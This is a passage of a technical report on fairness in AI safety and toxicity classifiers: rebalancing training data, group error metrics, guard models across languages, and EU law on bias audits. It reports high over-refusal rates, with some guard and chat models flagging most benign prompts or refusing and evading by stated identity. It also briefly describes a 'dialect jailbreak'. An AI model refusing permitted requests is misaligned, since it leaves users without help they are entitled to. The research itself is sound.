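| Language | Yes | Yes, from the text | Usually, less well for mixed languages |
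| Dialect | Seldom | Seldom | Often, with errors |
| Occupation | Usually only the topic | Only if the user claims it or the provider vets users | Partly, but attackers use the same vocabulary |

### Balancing without group as an input

If a classifier receives only text, balancing must change how it scores words, phrases and scripts, because it has no separate intercept for each group that balancing could shift. The size of the change depends on how much a text reveals about its group.

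Let n(a, y) be the number of training examples in the cell for group a and label y. If every cell counts equally, an ideal classifier gives a text x

balanced odds = real odds × [Σₐ P(a | x, y = 1) / n(a, 1)] / [Σₐ P(a | x, y = 0) / n(a, 0)].

In the earlier example, dialect A had 20 harmful and 80 benign messages, and dialect B had 10 harmful and 90 benign. Balancing multiplies the odds of harm by 80/20, or 4, for a text that is unmistakably in dialect A, and by 90/10, or 9, for one that is unmistakably in dialect B. If the text gives no clue to its dialect beyond what the label gives, the factor is 170/30, or about 5.7, in either dialect. For a model that took dialect as an input, the factor for such a text would still be 4 or 9, depending on the dialect.

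Words that both reveal the group and bear on harm can make equalised odds harder to achieve. This problem doesn't arise when the texts carry no clue to the group. For example, "exploit" is common among both security professionals and people planning an attack, so training that lowers the score for that word lowers it for both. The classifier can separate them only by the rest of the text, so it needs training examples that share vocabulary but differ in intent.

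An early version of Astroware's HaloGuard mistook non-Latin script for a sign of danger because its developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated matching harmless prompts too, so that each language appeared with both labels.

### Texts that mention an identity

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and Cloud Natural Language, and Clarifai. Most of their test data came from an existing collection of online comments that annotators had labelled for toxicity and the identities mentioned. For each attribute, they compared comments about one majority group, such as heterosexual people, with comments about all other groups combined. They added 1,147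 political comments from Reddit, which they labelled left-leaning or right-leaning.

OpenAI's service had the largest gaps overall. The share of comments it flagged differed by 13.2 percentage points between the two sexual orientation groups, by 7.4 points for gender, by 5.1 for ethnicity and by 3.3 for disability. Gaps could grow when a comment mentioned two attributes. The ethnicity gap, for example, was 10.4 points among comments that also mentioned gender.

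These figures measure demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier can violate. If 20% of the comments mentioning gay people were toxic and 7% of those mentioning straight people were, a perfect classifier would have a gap of 13 points, about the same as OpenAI's. Achara and Chhabra also measured conditional statistical parity, which makes the same comparison among comments that a separate model rated as negative towards the group. This removes some of the difference in content, but a negative comment isn't necessarily toxic. The comments came with toxicity labels, so the audit could also have reported true and false positive rates. The gaps are also absolute values, so they don't show which group the service flagged more.

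A small gap can be misleading too. Google's Cloud Natural Language had almost no gap, but it flagged a much larger share of comments than the other services, and a service that flagged everything would have none. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the gaps grew for Cloud Natural Language and shrank for Perspective. A ranking of services by fairness therefore depends on the threshold.

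*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested how well six general-purpose language models decide whether content should be flagged. One of its seven test sets, ToxiGen, has 100 benign and 100 toxic statements about social groups. The models' false positive rates on the benign statements were 1% for OLMo-2-7B, 12% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19% for Qwen2.5-32B, 33% for Gemma-2-9B, 61% for Mistral-7B and 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama and Mistral both flagged a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo had the lowest false positive rate, but it also missed 72% of the toxic statements.

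Identity mentions explain only part of this. Llama flagged nearly everything, including 86% of the benign items in a set of ordinary dialogues. Mistral flagged 27% of those items and Gemma 7%, both well below their rates on ToxiGen, which is consistent with identity words raising their scores. But the two test sets differ in other ways, and Hu doesn't break down the errors by the group mentioned. The prompt format also affects the error rate. On another test set, Llama's false positive rate fell from 97% to 33% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag".

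### Dialect and stated identity

The best-documented dialect gap concerns African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews 2019 work by Sap and colleagues, who found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Dialect gives some indication of a writer's background, but many Black Americans write in standard English, where a classifier has no dialect to react to.

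In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of dialect and stated identity on two chat models. They gave the models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the request in African American Vernacular English, Singapore English or standard English. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White. When dialect replaced the claim, the difference was 0.6 points.

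Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect lets users get past the model's safeguards. Their counts suggest that refusals fell mainly because the user no longer claimed to be Black, whether or not the user wrote in dialect. Most of the 1,743 refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and only 38 were explicit policy blocks. Gemma evaded the request 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times in African American Vernacular English and 95 times in standard English with no stated identity.

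The experiment tested a chat model's own refusals, not a separate safety classifier. It is still a warning for anyone auditing a classifier, because testing by stated identity and testing by dialect can produce very different results for the same population.

### Guard models across languages

Sabadin and colleagues come closest to measuring equalised odds directly, because they report both kinds of error in eleven languages. They tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether content is safe. The harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs or profanity, about 140 per language. The harmless cases resembled them on the surface, for example by quoting hate speech to condemn it.

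The table gives results for two of the guard models in five of the languages. AUC stands for the area under the ROC curve.

| | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 64% | 4% | 0.82 |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 0.77 | 64% | 3% | 0.79 |
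| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 69% | 16% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 57% | 40% | 0.54 |

Qwen3Guard has its lowest false positive rate in Hindi, but it misses more than three quarters of the hate in that language, so measuring only false positives would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group. Changing the threshold for each language wouldn't solve this, because an AUC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing. Native speakers who labelled the same cases averaged 86% accuracy across the two labels in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the texts are not too ambiguous to classify.

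The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 would pass the typical harmless case in French but flag it in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could narrow that gap, but the classifier would still barely distinguish harmful from harmless cases, with AUCs of 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

Some gap between the best-served and worst-served languages will appear by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points. They therefore compared each observed gap with the gap expected if the system treated all languages equally. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in missed hate was 69 points, against an expected 24, and the gap in false positives was 11 points, against an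 expected 12. The same check weakens their conclusion that PolyGuard over-flags Arabic the most, because PolyGuard's false positive rates vary across languages no more than chance would produce.

These error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the test cases were deliberately difficult. The guard models were also built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hateful statements. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops a rival approach to detecting harm. English is not always the best-served language. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, found that PolyGuard and another multilingual guard, CultureGuard, missed harmful content most often in English.

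HaloGuard provides a test on classifying requests, which its developers built it to do. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of harmful and safe training prompts in each language, but didn't achieve this. The table gives results for the smaller of their two models.

| Languages | Harmful share of training data | False positive rate | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 22% | 0.3% |
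| European and Hebrew | 27% | 16% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25% | 23% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 28% | 23% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 30% | 63% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 29% | 69% | 5.8% |

The accompanying text compares these results with a lower English false positive rate of 4.3%, from separate English benchmarks. Whichever English figure is right, the model flags about two thirds of safe prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The larger model still flags 61% and 53%, respectively.

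Astroware's developers attribute the false positives in these two groups of languages to a small share of harmful training prompts, but their own figures show three other groups with an even smaller share and far fewer false positives. A shortage of harmful examples should also lower a group's scores, not raise them. More likely, the model has learned too little about what safe prompts look like in these languages, which adjusting the ratio of labels can't fix. The developers recommend more and cleaner harmless examples for the Indic languages.

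### Biologists and security researchers

The main problem with occupation is that benign requests differ between groups. A virologist's ordinary question looks much more like a request for a biological weapon than a cook's does. This violates conditional independence, so balancing by occupation and label would probably still leave virologists with more false alarms. A provider that vets its users could give virologists a higher threshold, but would then miss more harmful requests from anyone who got through the vetting.

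There seem to be no public figures on how often safety classifiers wrongly flag biologists or security researchers compared with other users. Anthropic's 85% reduction in diverted biology requests is measured by topic rather than by profession. Evidence about deployed systems is generally scarce. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) attributes this scarcity to the risk that publishing details would help adversaries.

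The nearest substitute is a test of benign prompts that contain alarming words. On one such test, XSTest, Hu's six general-purpose models had false positive rates from 9% to 97%. Dedicated guard models did better across all of Hu's test sets, averaging false positive rates of 4% to 19%, but the two with the lowest rates missed 35% and 50% of harmful items. XSTest prompts are short questions that anyone might ask, so the results give little evidence of how a classifier would treat a researcher's technical work.

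### What European law allows

Auditors who want error rates by users' race or religion need data that European law protects. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, political opinions and health, unless an exception applies. The original Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as *EU digital laws mapping the interplays EU AI Act* explains, permitted such processing when it was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias in high-risk AI systems.

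*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act and moved the rule. It was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and is now in force. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces a reference to Article 10(5) with one to a new Article 4a.

The European Commission had proposed a broader permission that would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to a document from the Council of the EU. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies objected that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary and within a clearly defined scope, the National Law Review reports. The final law restored the requirement of strict necessity, according to the law firm VdA.

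The first paragraph of the new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lets providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally" process sensitive data if they meet several conditions. The first condition, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough to detect and correct bias.

"High-risk" is a legal category, and a content filter on a general chatbot doesn't clearly fall within it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments extend the legal basis for "certain bias-detection processing", which is not general permission to collect data on users' ethnicity. It also says the obligations for many high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

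The GDPR's limits on collecting sensitive data affect each kind of group differently. For groups mentioned in a text, an auditor can swap the identities in a test sentence without collecting data about real people. Language and occupation are not special categories in themselves, although a dialect label may reveal a user's ethnic origin. The case for collecting sensitive data is strongest for users' own demographics, because synthetic prompts can't show how people from different backgrounds write. A provider could also recruit volunteers, since the GDPR allows an exception for explicit consent, but they may not write as they would in private.

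## What happened when toxicity classifiers were rebalanced

Among the classifiers on which rebalancing has been tested, toxicity classifiers are the most similar to those that screen AI models. They score online comments for rudeness and abuse so that websites can hide or review the worst ones. Researchers group the comments by the identities they mention, such as gay people or Muslims, because they usually don't know who wrote a comment. Toxic comments are far more common than requests for help with weapons, so it is easier to find enough examples for each combination of group and label.

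### Adding benign texts

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 10% of all comments were toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Using the word as a sign of toxicity therefore reduced the network's errors on its training data.

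The team at Google's Jigsaw unit added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected words. They assumed that published articles were benign, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. For each word, they added passages until the toxic share of its examples matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. The method has the same target as Reweighing, which gives every group the overall base rate. The equity-directed bootstrap would have made half of each word's examples toxic.

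To test the result, Dixon and colleagues inserted about 50 identity terms into simple sentence templates, half of them toxic, and compared each term's error rates with the overall rates. They report sums of these differences, apparently over ten trained copies of each model. If so, the average difference in false positive rates fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11, and the average difference in false negative rates fell from about 7 to 6. A control model trained with 4,620 random article passages did not improve, so the benefit came from the identity terms, not the extra data. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

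### Measuring false alarms and misses without a threshold

Those error rates depend on one threshold, and websites choose their own. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed measures based on ranking. They compare comments that mention a given identity, the subgroup, with the remaining comments, the background. Each measure is an AUC calculated from a different pair of cells:

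- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and benign comments that both mention the identity.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with benign subgroup comments. A low value means that harmless mentions of the identity outscore real abuse, which leads to false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares benign background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value means that abuse mentioning the identity scores below harmless comments, which leads to misses.

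Suppose each cell contains two comments with these scores:

| | Benign | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Subgroup | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Subgroup, all scores lowered by 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6 |

Each AUC here is the share of four pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher than the benign one. With the original scores, subgroup AUC is 0.75, because the toxic comment at 0.6 scores below the benign one at 0.7. BPSN AUC is also 0.75, and BNSP AUC is 1. Lowering every subgroup score by 0.3 raises BPSN AUC to 1 and reduces BNSP AUC to 0.75. Subgroup AUC stays the same, so the classifier is no better at recognising toxicity in the subgroup. With a threshold of 0.55, the classifier at first flags one of the two benign subgroup comments and catches both toxic ones. After the change, it flags neither benign comment but misses one of the toxic ones.

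High values on all three AUCs don't guarantee equalised odds. If every subgroup score is slightly too high, but every toxic comment still scores above every benign one, all three AUCs equal 1, yet some thresholds will flag benign comments only in the subgroup. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares the scores of comments with the same label across groups. It is zero if a random subgroup comment outscores a random background comment half the time, and 0.5 if it always does. If the two groups have equal true positive rates at every threshold, the gap for toxic comments is zero, but a gap of zero guarantees only that the rates are equal at one or more thresholds.

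The toxicity model in Google's moderation service, Perspective, improved much more on one of the two kinds of measure than on the other. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version with the sixth, which Google had trained with the method of Dixon and colleagues. On the template sentences, BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", while BNSP AUC stayed at 1. But the average equality gap for benign sentences containing "gay" only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. A benign sentence with the word would still get a higher toxicity score than a benign background sentence about 97% of the time, so false positive rates would remain very unequal at some thresholds.

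Borkan and colleagues also released Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million real comments that became the standard test for this problem. Human raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, compared with 14% of those that mention women and 28% of those that mention homosexual people. On these comments, the sixth Perspective model improved mainly for texts under 100 characters, which made up most of the added training data. Across comments of all lengths, the two models differed little. Scores for comments mentioning Black or Asian people did not improve, and Google had added no benign texts for those groups.

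### Weighting every cell equally

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) tested full group-and-label weighting on 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, 8% of them toxic. Of these, 160,000 were used for training and 20,000 each for validation and testing. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, in three ways. One was ordinary training, which counted every comment equally. Another weighted each comment in inverse proportion to the size of its cell (its combination of group and label), with weights capped at 50 so that rare cells could not dominate.

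The last method was Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which trains on whichever group the model currently serves worst. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe its aim as minimising the largest training loss across a set of groups chosen in advance. In Surana's version each cell has a weight, and after every batch the program multiplies it by

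exp(0.001 × the cell's current loss).

Group DRO gives cells with high losses more weight as training goes on. Fixed weighting depends only on how many examples a cell has, while Group DRO also responds to how difficult those examples are.

The table shows both cross-group measures for the eight identities with enough test comments. A dash means the test set contained fewer than 50 toxic comments mentioning the identity.

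| Identity | Test comments | BPSN, ordinary | BPSN, weighted | BPSN, Group DRO | BNSP, ordinary | BNSP, weighted | BNSP, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Black | 146 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 | – | – | – |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 | – | – | – |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
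| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 | – | – | – |
| Female | 566 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Male | 506 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.914 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 | – | – | – |

Weighting raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities and lowered BNSP AUC for all four where Surana could measure it. The small example showed the same trade-off. Toxicity is more common among comments that mention these identities, so equalising the cells lowers their scores relative to background comments. Subgroup AUC did not change, so weighting did not help the model tell toxic comments from benign ones within a group. The model was poor at this for comments mentioning white people, with a subgroup AUC of 0.763 under ordinary training. Ionescu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they applied Reweighing to simulated data.

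The losses in BNSP AUC were large. For comments mentioning Christians, weighting lowered BNSP AUC by 0.12 while raising the other measure by 0.06. Group DRO lowered BNSP AUC by 0.048 and raised the other measure by 0.026. A website that worries mainly about silencing harmless discussion might accept the weighted model's trade-off, but a provider screening for dangerous requests would have more reason to refuse it.

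Surana doesn't report true and false positive rates separately, so these results don't show whether the classifier came closer to equalised odds at the threshold in use. At a threshold of 0.5, Surana reports only the difference in total error rate between each identity and the background. Weighting widened this difference for comments mentioning white people, Black people, women and men, and narrowed it for those mentioning Muslims, Christians and gay or lesbian people.

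Total error is a poor guide to equalised odds when base rates differ. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of toxic comments and flags 2% of benign ones in every group. Its total error rate is 5.0% where 8% of comments are toxic and 12.6% where 28% are, although it satisfies equalised odds exactly. Surana tried to fix the ordinary model with a separate threshold for each identity, but chose the thresholds to equalise total error, so the results aren't a fair test of that remedy. The thresholds barely changed the difference for comments mentioning white people, from 0.199 to 0.197, and raised it for those mentioning Muslims from 0.093 to 0.112.

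### Overconfident scores

Weighting also made the scores less reliable as probabilities. Surana measured this with expected calibration error, which sorts comments into bins by score and averages the difference between the predicted and observed share of toxic comments. With ordinary training, the error was 0.010 for background comments and 0.087 for those mentioning white people, a gap of 0.077. Weighting widened that gap to 0.232. It also widened the gap for comments mentioning Black people, from 0.085 to 0.230, and for the other six identities. Group DRO left no clear gap for any identity, but only because its scores were badly calibrated everywhere, with a background error of 0.118.

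Some of the gap under ordinary training is probably an artefact of sample size. Dividing 83 comments among 15 bins produces a calibration error by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated, while 18,217 background comments produce almost none. Several of Surana's estimates lie close to the bottom of their uncertainty intervals, which is some evidence of this effect. The comparison between training methods is more reliable because it uses the same comments each time, and small bins are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.077 to 0.232.

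The clearest sign of overconfidence comes from benign comments in three of the groups:

| Identity | Above 0.9, ordinary | Above 0.9, weighted | Above 0.99, ordinary | Above 0.99, weighted | Above 0.99, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.5% | 10.4% | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Muslim | 0.5% | 5.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Gay or lesbian | 0% | 6.4% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

One benign comment stated that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people. The ordinary model scored it 0.68 and the weighted model scored it 0.99. A website that automatically removed every comment scoring above 0.99 would have removed none of these benign comments with the ordinary model, but some from every group with the weighted model, even though BPSN AUC had improved.

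The percentages correspond to only about seven, five and four comments. At least one of Surana's "benign" examples also contains an insult, so a few of the high-scoring comments may be mislabelled. More importantly, a score of 0.99 isn't comparable between two models with differently distributed scores. A developer who retrained the classifier would set a new threshold, for example one that flags the same share of benign background comments as before. Surana doesn't report how many background comments exceeded 0.99, so we can't tell whether the three groups would still be worse off with a new threshold.

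The intercept shift that explained the hospital results doesn't explain these. In a group where 8% of comments are toxic, balancing should multiply the odds of toxicity by 11.5, which would raise a score of 0.03 to 0.26. Background calibration would then be far worse than the 0.025 that Surana measured. The average score of benign comments mentioning white people should also have risen, but it fell from 0.214 to 0.129. Most scores moved towards zero, while a few moved close to one. One plausible explanation is that the network memorised the few heavily weighted comments and became overconfident on anything that resembled them.

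Overconfidence also matters for human review, because providers often send reviewers the cases a classifier is unsure about. When Surana set aside the 30% of comments the ordinary model was least confident about, the model's error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error rate for comments mentioning white people was still 11 percentage points above the background rate. Under Group DRO, the error rate rose as more comments went to review.

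Surana's single-author study tests one small model on a dataset where most identities have a few hundred test comments or fewer. Surana calculated the uncertainty intervals by resampling the test comments, so they leave out differences between training runs. The study is also a weak test of Group DRO, because Surana had to slow the method's updates to keep training stable, and background comments still held 83% of the total weight. There seems to be no replication from 2025 or 2026, so the exact numbers deserve less trust than the overall pattern of fewer false alarms and more misses.

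### Why large networks can ignore weights

A logistic regression with few features can't fit every training example, so the weights determine how it trades mistakes on some examples against mistakes on others. A large neural network, however, may be able to classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018) studied the effect of weights in that case in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to separate cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After enough passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on how many test pictures the networks called dogs.

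The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, the model can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores. The loss then comes almost entirely from the examples nearest to the boundary, and training moves the boundary towards the position that leaves the widest margin on both sides. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Oversampling has the same weakness as weighting, because copying an example doesn't change where it lies. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a theory of this effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

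Developers usually stop training language models long before the weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to lose their effect, whereas developers usually make three or four. Surana made two, which is also well within the range where weights matter. But the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops, which the weighting formulas don't take into account. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Discarding examples from the larger class had a lasting effect, because it removes points near the boundary between the classes.

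Group DRO has a related problem. If the network fits all its training data, the loss is close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to train on. The unfairness appears only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO failed in large networks until they added a strong penalty on large parameters or stopped training early. With those changes, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

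### Simple balancing against Group DRO

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on Civil Comments and three other datasets, tuning each method carefully and repeating every run five times. They measured accuracy in the worst cell. Accuracy is the true positive rate in a toxic cell and one minus the false positive rate in a benign cell. If the worst cell has 72% accuracy, every group has a true positive rate of at least 72% and a false positive rate of at most 28%. The measure therefore limits how far the groups' error rates can differ, but doesn't require them to be equal.

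| Method on Civil Comments | Group labels used in training | Accuracy in the worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 61.3% |
| Discarding to balance labels | No | 51.2% |
| Weighted sampling to balance labels | No | 67.5% |
| Discarding to balance groups and labels | Yes | 71.8% |
| Weighted sampling to balance groups and labels | Yes | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% |

On Civil Comments, the toxicity dataset, balancing by group and label improved results for the worst-performing combination of group and label by more than ten points and did at least as well as Group DRO. Group DRO was clearly better on only one of the four datasets, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, where it reached 78.0% against 69.6% for weighted sampling. Discarding examples to balance only the labels made results on Civil Comments worse than no balancing at all, possibly because it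 removed most of the few examples in the rarest combinations.

These results are more encouraging than Surana's, perhaps partly because the cells are larger. For training, Idrissi and colleagues describe a coarse version of Civil Comments that records only whether a comment mentions any of eight identities. The smallest of its four cells has 12,731 comments, and weighting the cells equally would make each of those comments count about five times as much as an average comment. Surana split a smaller sample by individual identity and allowed weights of up to 50. However, coarse cells can hide differences between identities, and Idrissi and colleagues don't report calibration.

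Discarding comments worked as well as weighting, though it would keep only about 51,000 of the 269,000 comments in the coarse version. It also depended less on careful tuning. Without early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy in the worst cell fell by an average of 12 points with weighted sampling and 1.5 points with discarding across the four datasets. However, if the smallest of four cells has only 25 examples, discarding leaves just 100 in total.

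Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. All the accuracies above come from models selected by their accuracy in the worst cell of a labelled validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues instead selected models by average accuracy, worst-cell accuracy with weighted sampling fell by 17 points. A provider that can obtain only a few thousand texts with reliable group labels may therefore do better using them for validation than for training.

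### When the text determines the label

More data and better tuning can't help if the structure of the problem is wrong for balancing. The digit experiments by Schrouff and colleagues showed some of these failures, and their paper also gives conditions under which balancing succeeds. They divide the contents of an input into the part that bears on the label alone and everything else. Training on balanced data gives the best possible model, whose accuracy doesn't depend on how group and label are correlated, if two things hold:

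1. Among items with the same label, the relevant part has the same distribution in every group.
2. Within each group, everything else in the input is unrelated to both the label and the relevant part.

The first condition is the same conditional independence that equalised odds needed in the hospital data. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing preserves this independence where it already holds, but they do not expect balancing to create it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still help when a dataset violates them.

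Handwritten digits can satisfy both conditions because the label comes first. Someone decides to write a seven, and that decision shapes the picture. Toxicity labels come after the comment is written, when raters read it and judge it. In tasks of this kind, the first condition usually fails. Suppose that insults are equally common whether or not a comment mentions gay people, but that raters are quicker to call a comment toxic if it does. Among the comments labelled toxic, those mentioning gay people will then contain milder insults on average. Insults and mentions are therefore related among comments with the same label, even though they are unrelated across all comments.

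Schrouff and colleagues tested such a task with Amazon reviews. BERT had to predict from the text whether readers had found a review helpful. The researchers created two artificial groups by attaching different strings of letters to common words such as "the" and "my", and they correlated group with label. When only the labels were balanced, the equalised-odds gap was 0.54 on test data without the correlation, and accuracy in the worst group was 9%. Balancing by group and label reduced the gap to 0.06 and raised accuracy in the worst group to 40%. However, accuracy on data like the training set was only 57%, little better than chance, compared with 66% for the model with balanced labels.

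For this kind of task they recommend leaving the data unbalanced and penalising the model when its score distribution differs between groups. Combining the penalty with balancing made the results worse, because balancing links the group to the relevant part of the text and the penalty then destroys that link. The advice doesn't carry over easily to toxicity, because equal score distributions amount to demographic parity, and comments mentioning gay people may really be toxic more often. Also, when a sentence attacks a group, the mention of the group is part of what makes it toxic, so the text can't be cleanly divided into a relevant part and everything else.

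A developer who doesn't know the causal structure can still look for warning signs. One test used a classifier that detected blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the groups. Balancing reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.24 to 0.13. Pretraining the network on a large, general image collection improved accuracy but hardly changed the gap, so poor image recognition probably wasn't the cause. Penalising unequal scores within each label reduced the gap to 0.001 but left accuracy in the worst group at 15%. Schrouff and colleagues concluded that another attribute, correlated with both sex and hair colour, was probably involved.

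### Training on generated text

Balancing is normally limited to existing examples, but developers who generate their training data can add examples for any combination of group and label. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes prompts and answers for each kind, and further steps reword them, translate them and disguise them in the style of known attacks. Anthropic then trains classifiers on the results. If the training set lacks harmless chemistry questions in Hindi, the developers can generate ten thousand of them.

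Generating new examples with a language model avoids copying 25 examples 2,000 times, but unlike weighting, it trains the classifier on texts that may not resemble real ones. A model prompted for messages in African American English may produce a few stereotyped spellings and none of the grammar. The classifier could then have equal error rates on generated messages but very unequal ones on real messages, and a test set from the same generator wouldn't reveal the difference.

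The risk of a classifier learning a shortcut is greatest when harmful and harmless examples come from different sources. Real harmless prompts are plentiful and real harmful ones are scarce, so developers may collect the former and generate the latter. A classifier trained on this mixture can learn to recognise generated prose instead of harm, much as the early HaloGuard came to treat non-Latin script as dangerous. The Wikipedia passages that Dixon and colleagues added had the opposite bias, since they were all benign and encyclopaedic in style. A network could partly learn that encyclopaedic prose is harmless, which would do little to stop it from flagging a gay man's ordinary comments as toxic. Generating harmful and harmless examples in the same way, for every group, removes this particular shortcut.

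A classifier can fail even on real text if that text comes from a different source than its training data. Surana took the ordinary model, trained on comments from news sites, and tested it on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, without further training. Its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, close to guessing. Part of the drop may come from a change in the task, because Surana counted only posts labelled as hate speech as positive, so merely offensive posts counted as negative. But a classifier meant to screen real users needs a test on real text from each group, however its developers produced the training data.

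Some safety classifiers are general-purpose language models that receive a written policy in their prompt and judge each message against it. These have no classifier training set to rebalance, but their developers can reword the policy, add examples to the prompt or move the threshold. If that isn't enough, they can fine-tune the model on labelled messages, which can be balanced by group and label.

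## Group error rates at the strict thresholds that screening needs

Bhat and colleagues trained hospital models that came close to equalised odds but flagged about 44% of the patients who did not die by suicide. A chatbot that refused 44% of harmless requests would be useless, so AI providers set thresholds that only the highest-scoring benign messages reach. Balancing is useful to them only if it equalises error rates at those thresholds.

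### Published refusal rates

Anthropic has published refusal rates for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first generation raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another scored the model's answer during generation and could stop it midway.

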